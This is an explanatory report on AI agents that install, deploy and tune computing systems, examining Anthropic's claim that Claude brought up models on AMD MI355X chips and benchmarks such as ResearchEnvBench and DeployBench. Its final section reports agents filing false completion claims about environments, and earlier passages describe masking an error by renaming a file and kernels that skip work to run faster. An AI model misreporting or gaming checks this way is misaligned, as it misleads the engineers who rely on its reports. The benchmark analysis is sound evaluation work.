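# AI agents that set up, deploy and tune computing systems, and how far their work can be trusted

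## What it takes to make a computing system run, and what an agent does

In this field, an AI agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command to a computer, reads the result and chooses the next command. Agents now install software, deploy services, adjust their settings and write low-level code to make them faster, work that system administrators and performance engineers used to do. In the best-known claim about such work, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in 2026 that Claude had got part of one model running on AMD chips in about three days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*.

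Getting software to run takes effort even on an ordinary machine, because most programs rely on other programs, and developers often don't list which ones. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a study of files written in R, a language for statistics, which found that only 25% ran at the first attempt. In another study, over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code and text) did not list the outside packages they needed. More can go wrong on the specialised chips that run AI models.

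### The layers

A chatbot on the internet rests on a stack of hardware and software, and the person who types a question sees only the top of it. From the bottom up:

| Layer | What it does | On NVIDIA chips | On AMD chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic | H100, B200 | MI300X, MI355X |
| Driver | Lets the operating system control the chip | NVIDIA driver | amdgpu |
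| Toolkit | Supplies compilers, mathematical libraries and the runtime through which programs use the chip | CUDA | ROCm |
| Framework | Lets programmers describe a model as a series of operations | PyTorch, CUDA build | PyTorch, ROCm build |
| Kernels | Small programs, each of which carries out one computation on the chip | those in cuDNN and CUTLASS | those in AOTriton |
| Serving engine | Loads a model and answers requests to it | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM, SGLang |
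| Service | Gives users an address to reach and controls who may connect | a website or programming interface | the same |

(Confusingly, programmers also use "kernel" for the core of an operating system, which is something else.)

Each layer works only with certain versions of the layers beneath it. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* explains that a newer driver can run programs built with an older toolkit, but an older driver can run programs built with a newer toolkit only under certain conditions, and needs an extra package if the toolkit is from a newer major version. Higher layers have stricter requirements. vLLM contains many compiled kernels, and its *GPU* installation guide warns that these may fail with a different version of CUDA or PyTorch, or even with the same version of PyTorch built with different options. On AMD hardware, vLLM generally needs ROCm 6.3 or later, but MI350 chips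 need 7.0 or later.

Red Hat (2026), whose engineers assemble this stack for customers, reports that ROCm 6.4 and PyTorch 2.9.1 together bring in more than 25 packages that someone has to compile from source and keep compatible with one another. *Breaking the Dependency Chaos* (2026) cites 235 real cases from the public repository of Python packages in which even slight changes to the permitted versions could cause new conflicts and failed installations.

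### Four jobs

Setting up means getting a program to run on a machine at all. The person or agent doing this supplies the program's environment, which is the driver, libraries, settings and data it needs.

Deploying makes the running program available to others. It requires a network address and rules about who may connect. Engineers usually start the new version in staging, a test copy that no customer relies on, before they move it to production, the live system. Programs that call one another identify themselves with access tokens, strings of characters that work like passwords. For instance, one of the start commands in vLLM's guide gives the service a token for Hugging Face, the site from which it downloads the model. Anyone who can read a token can use it, and an agent that starts a service this way can generally read the token.

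Tuning starts with a system that already works and aims to make it do more work per second, respond sooner or cost less to run. The two ways to do this are to change settings, which are the parameters a system exposes for adjustment, and to write new code, often a kernel.

Operating is everything that keeps the system alive afterwards: noticing faults, restarting what has crashed, applying updates, adding machines when traffic grows.

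Each job requires different evidence that it was done properly. A good test run can show that a set-up works. Showing that a deployment works takes a correct answer to a request from outside the machine, and showing that tuning helped takes two measurements under the same conditions. Operation has to be observed over time, because an afternoon's test cannot show that a service will stay up for a year. An agent may set up a system very well without deploying, tuning or operating it.

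### The loop, in one small case

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to start vLLM on a server with an NVIDIA GPU. The agent installs the newest build of vLLM alongside the existing PyTorch and tries to load it. It runs into a common kind of problem, an error saying that libcudart.so.13, the CUDA 13 runtime, is missing.

The agent runs two more commands. One prints the driver's details and shows that it supports CUDA up to version 12.8. The other lists the installed packages and shows that PyTorch was built for CUDA 12.8 but vLLM for CUDA 13.0. A new driver might fix this, but installing it would require a restart and could disrupt other programs on the machine, so the agent instead removes the new vLLM, installs a build for CUDA 12.8 and repeats the test. This time the library loads. The agent starts the vLLM server, sends it a short question, gets a sensible answer and stops.

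The model itself only reads and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, here a shell command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model for the next reply. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that received a research paper and its code and wrote shell commands to run in a container (a compartment on the machine with its own files and libraries). The loop continued until the code ran or the agent reported that it had no more repairs to try.

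A harness can also limit the damage from a wrong guess. Matter describes an example in Repo2Run, an agent that sets up Python projects. The harness saves a snapshot of the container before any command that might change it and restores the snapshot if the command fails.

In the invented case, the agent judged its own success based on one short question. Engineers who want better evidence add a verifier, which is a test or separate judge that decides whether the result is correct. This matters because removing an error message is often easier than removing its cause. For example, the agent could have given the old runtime file the new file's name. The missing-file error would have disappeared, but a more obscure failure would probably have followed, either immediately or during a later computation that the short question didn't trigger.

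### What "faster" refers to

A service's speed can be measured by its throughput, the work it completes per second, or its latency, the time one request waits for its answer. Improving one can worsen the other. *AgentServe* (2026) notes that when a serving engine handles more requests at once, each user may wait longer for each word even though total output stays high. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measured several engines on a set of school mathematics problems. For two models of about 30 billion parameters, SGLang produced the most text per second, but LMDeploy had the shortest average wait for the first piece of an answer. Whoever pays for the machine would therefore call SGLang faster, while a user waiting for a reply would call LMDeploy faster.

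Published latency and throughput figures are often ambiguous. According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026), "latency" may mean the time a chip spends on a single sample, the median time for a batch, or the full response time including the queue. "Throughput" may mean the maximum rate at which a machine can process a backlog of work, or the rate it sustains for live users within a promised response time.

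A speed-up also depends on the baseline, the version used for comparison. The speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one, so a slow baseline makes it larger. Singh and colleagues cite measurements of one image-recognition network on one small NVIDIA board. The network took 2.3 milliseconds under the fastest of five software frameworks and 285 under the slowest, so someone who switched from the slowest to the fastest could report a 125-fold speed-up without writing any better code. Accuracy also differed between the frameworks, by up to 4.6 percentage points. Even a minor update to a library of kernels can shift performance by 10 to 30%, so an update between the two measurements could hide a modest gain or create the appearance of one.

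### Scripts, statistical tuners and agents

People automated these jobs long before language models. An installation script is a fixed list of commands, and a Dockerfile is a similar list for building a container. Other static tools work out which packages a program needs from its source code. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) points out that these tools do this once, before any command runs, and therefore miss requirements that show up only when something fails. *EnvPilot* (2026) notes that Dockerfiles depend on a complete and correct specification, and that someone still has to troubleshoot when the software they rely on changes.

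Anthropic distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools, from workflows, in which the programmer's code fixes the path in advance. According to *STELLAR* (Egersdoerfer, Carns and colleagues, 2025), giving the model this control makes the system somewhat less reliable but is worthwhile when each step depends on the result of the last.

Set-up work fits that description, but the evidence in favour of agents is mixed. Matter reports that Repo2Run built a working environment in 86.0% of cases and pipreqs, a static tool, in 6.0%. But pipreqs is a weak comparison because it does little more than list the packages that a program imports, and Repo2Run counts an environment as working if the test software can find the project's tests, even if those tests fail. Matter also summarises EnvBench, a benchmark on which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the failure rate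 for Python projects from 28.57% to 5.78%. On projects in Java and related languages, a fixed script did better than the agent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well reverse the Java result.

Repo2Run combines the two methods. At the end, it turns the commands that worked into a Dockerfile, a script that anyone can read and run again, and rebuilds the environment from it.

For tuning, the older rival is statistical search. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) states the problem formally. Let θ be one complete choice of settings, Θ the set of all permitted choices, c the context (which includes the workload) and f(c, θ) the performance that results. The tuner looks for

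θ* = argmax f(c, θ), over all θ in Θ,

that is, the choice with the highest performance in that context. Trying everything is hopeless: thirteen settings with five values each already give about 1.2 billion combinations. Bayesian optimisation, a common way round this, starts with a few trial runs. It fits a statistical model that predicts the performance of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is, runs the candidate with the best mix of promise and uncertainty, adds the result and fits the model again. OtterTune, an early tuner of this type for databases, used Gaussian processes as its statistical model, as *L2T-Tune* (2025) describes. Reinforcement-learning tuners instead treat the search as a series of moves and learn from the outcome of each.

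A tuner of this kind can work without information about what a setting does. An agent can read the manual and the logs, guess why the system is slow and change the relevant setting. Egersdoerfer and colleagues modelled STELLAR on how human experts do this. It tunes Lustre, a file system that spreads data over many machines. STELLAR picked 13 of more than 150 settings to tune and typically finished within five attempts, reaching speeds up to 7.8 times those of the default settings. They cite hundreds to thousands of trials for statistical and machine-learning tuners.

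That contrast comes from the literature, not from a direct comparison. The team did not run a statistical tuner alongside STELLAR, arguing that such tuners take too long and cannot handle 13 settings at once. It compared STELLAR with human experts instead. Relying on manuals also has a drawback, because they go out of date. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database PostgreSQL still ships with a cost estimate for disk access that suits spinning disks. Some tuners combine reading with statistical search. GPTuner uses a language model to extract candidate values from manuals, then searches among them by Bayesian optimisation.

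### Three things to test

The first thing to check when an agent reportedly gets a system running is whether the system works. Red Hat once shipped a build of xFormers, a library of model components, that compiled and installed without errors but contained no kernels for AMD chips, because one variable was missing from the build environment. Weeks later, vLLM crashed when it reached a particular computation on an MI300X. Human engineers had built that package with an established process, and an agent that checks only whether installation succeeded can make the same mistake.

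The gain from tuning may not last, because the best settings depend on the context c, and contexts change. Lin and colleagues found a PostgreSQL configuration that raised throughput by 35.2% on a mostly-read workload, but lowered it by 4.3% on a mostly-write workload and made analytical queries up to 18.6% worse. A shop whose customers start to buy more and browse less could lose its gain even if nobody changes a setting.

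An agent's work can also go wrong while no one is watching. Many of the settings that STELLAR adjusts require root privileges, the right to change anything on a machine, so its developers tested it on a ten-machine research cluster rather than on large production systems. An engineer can read an installation script in full before giving it such rights, but an agent produces its commands as it works, so a person can either check each one before it runs or read the log after the commands have taken effect.

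## What "without human code edits" means: Claude on AMD hardware

On 23 July 2026, the chip maker AMD launched Helios, a rack that links 72 of its newest AI chips, at an event in San Francisco. Tom Brown, co-founder and chief compute officer of Anthropic, spoke there about an older AMD chip, the MI355X. According to a transcript of the keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), AMD had supplied a rack of these chips for Anthropic to evaluate. Anthropic expected the work to take a long time, because moving to a new kind of chip always had. Instead, a single engineer connected the rack to Claude, asked it to "bring up this machine" and left it running over the weekend. By the end, Anthropic had a graph showing that its leading model's performance on the rack kept improving.

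Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, added that she had asked her staff whether they were helping this engineer. They told her Anthropic had said it didn't need any help. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) says Anthropic declined an offer of help, a slightly stronger claim than Su made on stage.

Two days later, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) described the work differently in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Brown himself used a command called "/goal" to get Anthropic's internal inference stack (the software that runs its models) working on AMD hardware. On stage, Brown had spoken of an unnamed engineer and had not mentioned a command.

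### What Anthropic told investors

In November, Anthropic made a video for prospective investors ahead of its initial public offering. Tom's Hardware reports the narration, the accompanying slide and the slide's small print. According to the narration, Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, got Claude running on AMD in three days with "basically no human intervention" and "ported or wrote almost 100% of the kernels", a job that had previously taken dozens of engineers months.

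In the footnote, Anthropic limits the three-day figure to "prompt processing for one Anthropic model" on MI355X chips, at "a useful level of performance". It also says the old figure of six to twelve months is an estimate based on its past experience with new accelerators.

The prospectus, the legal document behind the share sale, is vaguer still. Anthropic filed the first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and an amended one on 10 November. In the amended version, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, Anthropic says its engineering teams bring new chip platforms into production "more quickly" by "leveraging Claude", but it names no chip and gives no number of days. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, which may explain the caution. The form also carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

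### One run or two

| | AMD's event, July | Investor video and slide, November |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude, version not given | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hardware | A rack of MI355X chips | MI355X chips |
| People | One engineer | "Basically no human intervention" |
| Time | A weekend | About three days |
| What ran | Anthropic's "leading model" | Prompt processing for one model |
| Speed | A rising graph, no figures | "Useful", no figures |

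These look like two descriptions of one event. Friday evening to Monday evening is three days, the chip is the same, and Anthropic only began working with AMD's GPUs in 2026. But Anthropic hasn't confirmed that they are the same event, and the match isn't exact, because a "leading model" with a performance graph sounds like more than prompt processing.

If there was only one run, "basically no human intervention" could mean that an engineer connected the rack, gave the instruction and perhaps checked on it on Sunday. If there were two, we can't tell from Brown's July story how much people did in the three-day run, which could have been a second attempt that used what they learned from the first.

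### Edits are a poor measure of autonomy

Anthropic has not said in either account that Claude did the job without human code edits. Brown's remarks on stage did not address who edited what. "Basically no human intervention" is in one way a bigger claim than "without human code edits", since it covers advice and restarts as well as edits, but "basically" allows for some of each. "Almost 100%" refers only to kernels, which are one layer of the software. The word "autonomously" comes from the headline in Tom's Hardware.

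Even a confirmed count of zero human edits would show little about how autonomously the agent worked. An engineer could read the log every hour and type instructions such as "the results go wrong on long inputs, so split the computation into blocks", doing the hardest thinking without editing any code. A run in which an engineer only corrects one mistyped file name would be far more autonomous, even though it includes a human edit.

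### What was running after three days

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, prefill (or prompt processing), it processes the whole prompt in parallel. In the second, decode, it generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Prefill therefore tends to need more arithmetic and decode more memory bandwidth, as Su said at *Advancing AI 2026*. A kernel that suits one stage may be slow at the other, so engineers often write a separate kernel for each.

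Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic hasn't said whether decode worked too. With prefill alone, the rack could take in a question but could not write an answer at a usable speed. That may still have been useful, because some operators run the two stages on different machines. AMD announced such a product with Cerebras, another chip maker, at the July event. Anthropic might have wanted AMD's chips only for prefill, or it might have reported only the half that was finished.

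"Useful" is just as vague, since it could mean fast enough for a test or cheap enough to serve paying customers. Anthropic has published neither a tokens-per-second figure nor a comparison with the same model on NVIDIA's chips, and no outside party has reported a measurement. Anthropic's chart for investors shows the old and new methods both reaching "~100%", with no indication of what the percentage measures.

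Taken at face value, three days is 60 to 120 times faster than the six to twelve months that earlier projects took. However, nobody timed a team of engineers on the same task in 2026. The earlier projects may have included decode, several models and all the work of making a service reliable, in which case the two figures cover different amounts of work. The earlier chips may also have been harder to work with. Anthropic already ran its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which are not GPUs. AMD's programming layer, HIP, is close enough to NVIDIA's CUDA that AMD offers a tool, HIPify, to convert CUDA code to HIP.

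The agent surely accounts for some of the saving. Even if a fair comparison cut the ratio to ten, a month's job would have shrunk to three days. But the published figures aren't enough to work out the fair ratio.

### Six questions about autonomy

The word "autonomous" does not distinguish among several tasks that an agent or different people might do: set the goal, grant access to the machine, supply the knowledge, write the code, judge the result, and accept it into service. An agent can do one of these alone and depend on people for the rest.

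A person set the goal. Anthropic had chosen the chip and wanted to evaluate it, and the engineer asked Claude to bring the machine up. We don't know how precise the instruction was. "Bring up this machine" alone would leave the agent to decide what counted as success. A request for a certain speed, with outputs matching another chip's to within a stated error, would have settled much of the difficulty in advance. The graph implies that someone had picked a quantity to improve, but it could have been the engineer or Claude. The command that Shan and colleagues mention is consistent with a written target, but no one has published one.

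People also gave Claude its access. AMD provided the rack, and the engineer connected it. Claude must also have been able to use the model and at least some of the code that runs it, which are among Anthropic's most valuable secrets. Anthropic hasn't described the permissions, so it isn't known whether Claude could change anything on the machine, whether it could reach the internet, or what separated the rack from the company's other systems.

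Anthropic's engineer had a rack available for a whole weekend. Anyone who wants to repeat the result will need similar access to hardware, because an agent has to run a kernel on the real chip to find out whether it works and how fast it is. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's own engineers are short of GPUs for work that spans several machines. Each engineer used to need a couple of machines for this work, but can now run dozens of agents that all need chips to test on.

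#### Where the knowledge came from

How much Claude had to work out for itself depends on what it was given to read, and Anthropic hasn't published a list. Porting a kernel means rewriting an existing one for a different chip, so the word "ported" suggests that at least some of the kernels had earlier versions. An earlier version helps a great deal because it specifies the computation exactly, and the agent can run it on the old chip to get correct outputs for checking the new version.

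Porting still takes skill. For example, AMD's data-centre chips of this generation run threads in groups of 64, while NVIDIA's run them in groups of 32, so a kernel that implicitly relies on groups of 32 can produce wrong numbers if it is translated literally. To run fast, a kernel also has to fit its data into the new chip's memories, which differ in size and speed from the old one's. But porting is a much better-defined problem than writing a serving system from scratch.

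AMD's public code was probably another source. Brown credited the company's open platform for the weekend's result, and Shan and colleagues argue that AMD is well placed for work by agents because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that gets a baffling error from an open compiler can look up the code that produced it. Claude can also search the web, where what it finds is largely the work of other engineers. Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of AI software, told the magazine EE Times in April that web search was a reason to prefer Claude to HIPify, according to Tom's Hardware.

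AMD has since begun to package its knowledge for agents. At the July event it introduced ROCm.ai, which works with existing coding agents such as Claude, Codex and Cursor. It has three parts, according to *Advancing AI 2026*. The base is ROCm itself. On top of that is Hyperloom, which analyses a workload, tries settings and kernels, and repeats this until it meets a performance goal. The third part is a collection of "AI skills". A skill is generally a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a coding agent loads when a task calls for it.

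Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Elangovan about the same system in *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents*. The system's agents measure where a workload spends its time, tune kernels and keep looking for further speedups.

Vamsi Boppana, AMD's senior vice president of AI, demonstrated this on stage by asking an agent to optimise the model MiniMax M3, running in vLLM on MI355X chips. He said a developer would normally have to find the right vLLM options, model recipe and environment variables, and might also need to write new kernels. The agent first fetched a recipe that was already known to work. It then measured the workload, tested kernels and settings, and wrote its own kernel. AMD reported a gain of 38% in tokens per second.

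Somebody had worked out that recipe beforehand, and an agent with a good recipe needs little help during the run. A low count of human interventions can therefore reflect a capable agent, thorough documentation or both, and Anthropic's account doesn't show which. AMD announced ROCm.ai on the day Brown spoke, and nobody has said that Claude had access to any of it during the weekend. If Su's account is right, AMD's engineers didn't assist in person, but their published code and manuals may have helped a good deal.

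#### Who wrote, who checked and who signed off

If the investor video is accurate, Claude wrote most of the kernels. "Almost 100%" is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how it counted. Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which a few kernels can handle. If Claude wrote 95 kernels out of 100 and took the other five from AMD's libraries, those five could account for most of the running time or very little of it. Anthropic also hasn't said who wrote the code around the kernels, such as the part that loads the model and divides it among chips.

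The only check that anyone has described is the graph of speed, which can't show that the answers are right. A kernel that skips part of its work will often run faster. Anthropic was in a good position to test for this because it already ran its models on other chips, so it could have given both systems the same prompt and compared the numbers. It would be odd if nobody had done so before Brown told the story to an audience of chip engineers, but Anthropic hasn't described such a test. It also hasn't said whether a person or Claude decided that performance had become useful.

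Boppana's remarks about AMD's own work describe both people checking agents' work and agents checking their own. He said that engineers are sceptical when they first see a good AI-written kernel, so they run more tests and try to break it. Later in the same talk, he said that agents had profiled a workload, proposed kernels and validated all of the results. In his last demonstration, an agent deployed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a Helios rack, and the audience saw the model write a short poem. That is an even weaker test, because a faulty kernel can easily go unnoticed in a short poem, as it can with the one short question in the invented vLLM case.

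Whether Claude's code was accepted into service is the least documented part of the case. AMD referred in a press release of 22 July to Anthropic's "existing use" of MI355X chips, but that use may not include serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. The chips could therefore be running experiments. Even if they do serve customers, engineers may have rewritten Claude's kernels first. Anthropic discusses production only in its prospectus, where it credits its engineering teams, helped by Claude.

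People set the goal and gave Claude access, and Claude appears to have written nearly all the kernels. The public record doesn't have enough detail to establish who supplied the knowledge, judged the results or accepted the work.

### OpenAI's few days

OpenAI gave a similar-sounding account at the same event. Philippe Tillet of OpenAI, who created Triton, a language for writing kernels, was asked about the Helios racks the company had received. According to *Advancing AI 2026*, he replied that a single engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked, and that OpenAI still had to improve the performance.

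The engineer who spent a few days on Helios was confirming that a system worked, and Tillet did not say that an agent had done this or what tools the engineer had used. He spoke enthusiastically about agents, but separately. He said they had become very good at writing kernels over the previous six months and were taking over the work of kernel engineers "in a sense". AMD's open compiler had let OpenAI's agents learn to write very low-level code, down to the order of individual instructions. He also said that agents need the right context as well as ability, so OpenAI and AMD were working on both.

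The few days also followed a long preparation. Tillet says OpenAI and AMD began working together on the chip's design years earlier, when it was an early prototype. Engineers from both companies had worked on the software, including the compiler. Anthropic's engineer, by contrast, reportedly worked without AMD's help on a chip that was new to Anthropic. A short completion time can equally result from an able agent or from years of groundwork by people, so it is weak evidence about agents without an account of what was in place at the start.

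OpenAI's timetable also suggests how long it can take to get from confirming that a system works to running a live service. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of infrastructure, said at the event that the racks had arrived three months earlier, which would be around April. According to AMD's press release for the event, *AAI 2026* (2026), OpenAI will bring Helios online from the fourth quarter of the year, about six months after the racks arrived. Software is only part of the reason, since AMD did not plan to start general shipments until the end of September. But confirmation took one engineer a few days, and months later the two companies' engineers were still optimising the software together.

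### How much weight the case can bear

The best reason to believe the substance of Brown's story is Anthropic's subsequent deal with AMD. On 22 July, the day before he spoke, the companies announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next chips, the MI450 series, which is about as much power as a large city uses. Anthropic would have been reckless to order so many if it had found AMD's chips nearly impossible to program. Brown presented the weekend as part of the thinking that led to the deal, and Fierce Network also describes it as an evaluation that came before the commitment.

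The order is evidence that Anthropic expects to get its models running on AMD's chips at a reasonable cost. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic expects to do that. Anthropic might expect Claude to do nearly all the work, or it might expect to assign fifty engineers to the job and consider that money well spent. It also had another reason to buy. Anthropic says in its filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, and a buyer with that shortage will take chips that are awkward to program. The order is also for "up to 2 gigawatts", which is a maximum, and the first gigawatt is due to start arriving in the first half of 2027.

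AMD has also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, its customer. Under the same agreement, the two companies are using Claude to speed up the development of ROCm, and AMD is adopting Claude widely among its engineers. AMD gains if buyers come to believe that NVIDIA's software no longer ties them to NVIDIA's chips. Anthropic gains because it sells Claude as a tool for software engineering, and the AMD work is good advertising for it. Anthropic was also asking investors to value a company that runs its models on four families of chips, a strategy that looks better if it can move between them cheaply. That ability also strengthens its position in negotiations with all its suppliers.

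Tom's Hardware argues that the November claim deserves more weight than AMD's earlier ones because Anthropic buys chips rather than sells them. A buyer does have less reason to flatter the hardware, but the claim was mostly about Claude, which Anthropic sells. NVIDIA and AMD are also among seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, so both have an interest in how the shares perform. OpenAI isn't neutral about AMD either, since it holds warrants for up to a tenth of AMD's stock, according to Fierce Network.

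SemiAnalysis comes closest to an expert outsider. Its staff use ROCm every day and say they report more bugs in it than anyone else. They once gave AMD no chance of catching up with NVIDIA in AI chips. Shan and colleagues now rate AMD's prospects as very good if it solves its production problems and finds enough GPUs for its own developers. They cite Brown's weekend as an example of the change, but they repeat his account and do not report testing Claude's kernels.

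The evidence supports a modest version of the claim fairly well: an agent wrote or ported most of the kernels for a substantial part of the job, in days and with little help. It had ample hardware, a model that already ran elsewhere and probably a lot of existing code. Even so, this is a large change from how such work used to be done. The evidence doesn't establish that the code was correct, that it was competitive with NVIDIA's or that it went into service unchanged. It also covers only one success, which Anthropic chose to publicise. If Claude failed at similar attempts on other chips or at other times, Anthropic had no reason to tell investors.

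Much of the low-level work will need redoing for the MI450 chips that Anthropic has ordered, because they use a completely different instruction set from the MI355X. This will be a second trial, but it will be a real test only if Anthropic publishes what it left out the first time: the instruction it gave Claude, the code and documents Claude started with, every message from a person during the run, the speed of both prefill and decode, and a comparison of the outputs with those from another chip.

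## Setting up an environment: when it counts as working

Anthropic has not said which checks Claude's work on the AMD rack had to pass. Researchers who test agents on set-up do publish their checks, and these vary so much that the same environment can pass in one study and fail in another. It helps to define "working" as a ladder:

1. The packages install without an error.
2. Imports succeed, meaning that when the code asks for a package, Python finds it.
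3. The framework, such as PyTorch, recognises the accelerator.
4. The real program starts and computes something.
5. The program runs on several accelerators at once, which also requires software that passes data between them.

Many checks are weak tests of whether an environment works. *EnvBench* (2025) covers 994 repositories, which are folders holding a project's code and documents. For the 329 Python projects, a tool scans the code for missing packages without running it. The other 665, in Java and related languages, only have to compile. *EnvPilot* goes further and requires the project's own tests to run to completion, but a language model decides from the logs whether they did.

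### From a visible chip to a running program

In *ResearchEnvBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on all but the lowest rung. They collected 44 repositories of AI research code, all created since January 2024 and most needing a GPU. Each agent started in a container with two NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs and a working driver, but no PyTorch or CUDA toolkit. It could run commands and add files but was not allowed to change the project's existing source code. Once the agent stopped or ran out of time, they froze the container and ran checks the agent had never seen.

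They tried four combinations of model and harness. Two used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, one with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other with GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 in a harness called NexAU.

| Check | GPT-5.1-Codex | Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | NexAU, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
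| Imports still missing | 23.6% | 26.6% | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Framework recognises the GPU | 35 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 41 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Program runs without a GPU | 17 of 29 | 16 of 29 | 15 of 29 | 16 of 29 |
| Program runs on one GPU | 19 of 43 | 21 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Program runs on several GPUs | 11 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The totals differ because the team left out projects that cannot run in a given way. The big drop is between detecting the GPU and using it. With Sonnet 4.5, PyTorch or its equivalent detected the GPU in 41 projects, but only 18 programs ran on it. In at least 22 projects, a check that the GPU was detected would have passed even though the program did not run on it.

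The best multi-GPU result was 12 of 32 projects (37.5%), only one more than the worst, so the test doesn't show which agent is better at this. If the 32 projects were a random sample of such code, the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 55%. The checks are also lenient in that they use the smallest feasible run and don't test whether the resulting numbers are right, which the team leaves to future work.

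An agent that does well on one check can also do badly on another. GPT-5.1-Codex left the fewest missing imports but did worst at getting the GPU recognised. An import check looks for a package by name, whereas using a GPU requires the right build of it. In Meta's Sapiens project, two agents installed mmcv, a computer vision library. A plain import of it may well succeed, but training failed because the agents had not supplied the library's compiled extension, which has to match the installed versions of PyTorch and CUDA exactly. Both agents spent more than ten minutes on Sapiens and filled over 11 gigabytes of disk without supplying that extension. Red Hat's engineers made much the same mistake with xFormers.

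Several projects also would not train without a logging tool such as TensorBoard, which a person would have installed as soon as the error appeared. Others mixed PyTorch with a second framework that the agent hadn't expected. More effort did not obviously help. NexAU used about twenty times as many tokens as GPT-5.1-Codex but got the same number of programs running on several GPUs.

### What the scores looked like in 2025, and since

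Agents scored low on the first large benchmarks. In *EnvBench*, the best agent, which used GPT-4o and a shell, correctly set up 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the Java and related ones. Matter's much lower failure rate for Python must cover a narrower set of failures, perhaps only scripts that stop with an error. The Python test may be too strict as well as too shallow, because it can count a package as missing when only an optional feature needs it.

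*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) contains 93 tasks that start from a bare Linux system. The agent has to install packages, resolve version conflicts, initialise databases or start background services, and a fixed command is then run to check whether it succeeded. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, completed 38.9 to 57.4% of the repository tasks and 20.0 to 53.3% of the local database tasks.

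Published results for models released in 2026 range from 7.8% to 92%, depending on the model and the test. The highest is from *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026), whose agent passed the test on 92% of 100 Python projects drawn from EnvBench. The agent stores fixes that worked on earlier projects, tries the relevant ones on new projects and returns to a snapshot when a fix fails.

The 7% and 92% figures come from different tests. Zhou and colleagues kept only projects that had tests, and rated 44 of the 100 as low in difficulty. They also replaced the import check with two agents, a "prosecutor" that looks for faults in the finished environment and a "judge" that checks each reported fault. This is a more sensible test than counting imports, but both agents ran on Qwen3.5-plus, the same model that had done the set-up. They report a 19% lead over Claude Code, but Claude Code also ran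 on Qwen, so the result compares the harnesses and doesn't show how well a Claude model would have done.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. Despite its name, it tests set-up in the sense used here. An agent receives a research paper, its code and a new cloud machine without even a GPU driver, and has between 10 and 60 minutes to get one of the paper's experiments running. A hidden verifier then runs a short version of the experiment and checks for the expected output. The 51 papers date from 2008 to 2025. The researchers wrote a set-up script for every task and all 51 passed, so an agent's failure can't be due to an impossible task.

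GPT-5.3-Codex did best, solving 26 of the 51 tasks, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 24, Gemini-3.1-Pro with 14, Grok-4.20 with six and GPT-5.4-Mini with four. Old code was harder for all five, often because it no longer worked with current compilers and libraries. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 40.0% of the projects from 2011 to 2018 and 53.7% of the more recent ones. One of the older projects, a data store called SILT, needed a part of an outside library that no longer exists. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line replacement and edited eight other files, after which SILT built and ran. GPT-5.4-Mini changed some names and paths, then got stuck and gave up.

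Newer models would probably do better. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 84 to 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 practical command-line tasks. That benchmark also covers work other than set-up, so the figure can't be converted into a DeployBench score.

### When the agent says it has finished

An engineer who hands this work to an agent will usually learn the result from the agent's own report. In ResearchEnvBench, each agent had to fill in a form giving the location of Python, the versions it had installed and what the environment could do. ResearchEnvBench compared these forms with the results of its hidden checks and counted 20 false claims by Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, 18 by Claude Code with GLM-4.7, 16 by NexAU and 4 by GPT-5.1-Codex. Of the 58 false claims, 55 were about capabilities, such as saying that the program would run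 on several GPUs when it did not. The agents had often inferred these capabilities from a clean installation log without running the program.

GPT-5.1-Codex did so well partly because it left fields empty when it was unsure. A blank is more useful to an engineer than a wrong answer, but the measure doesn't penalize blanks, so an agent that left the whole form empty would get a perfect score.

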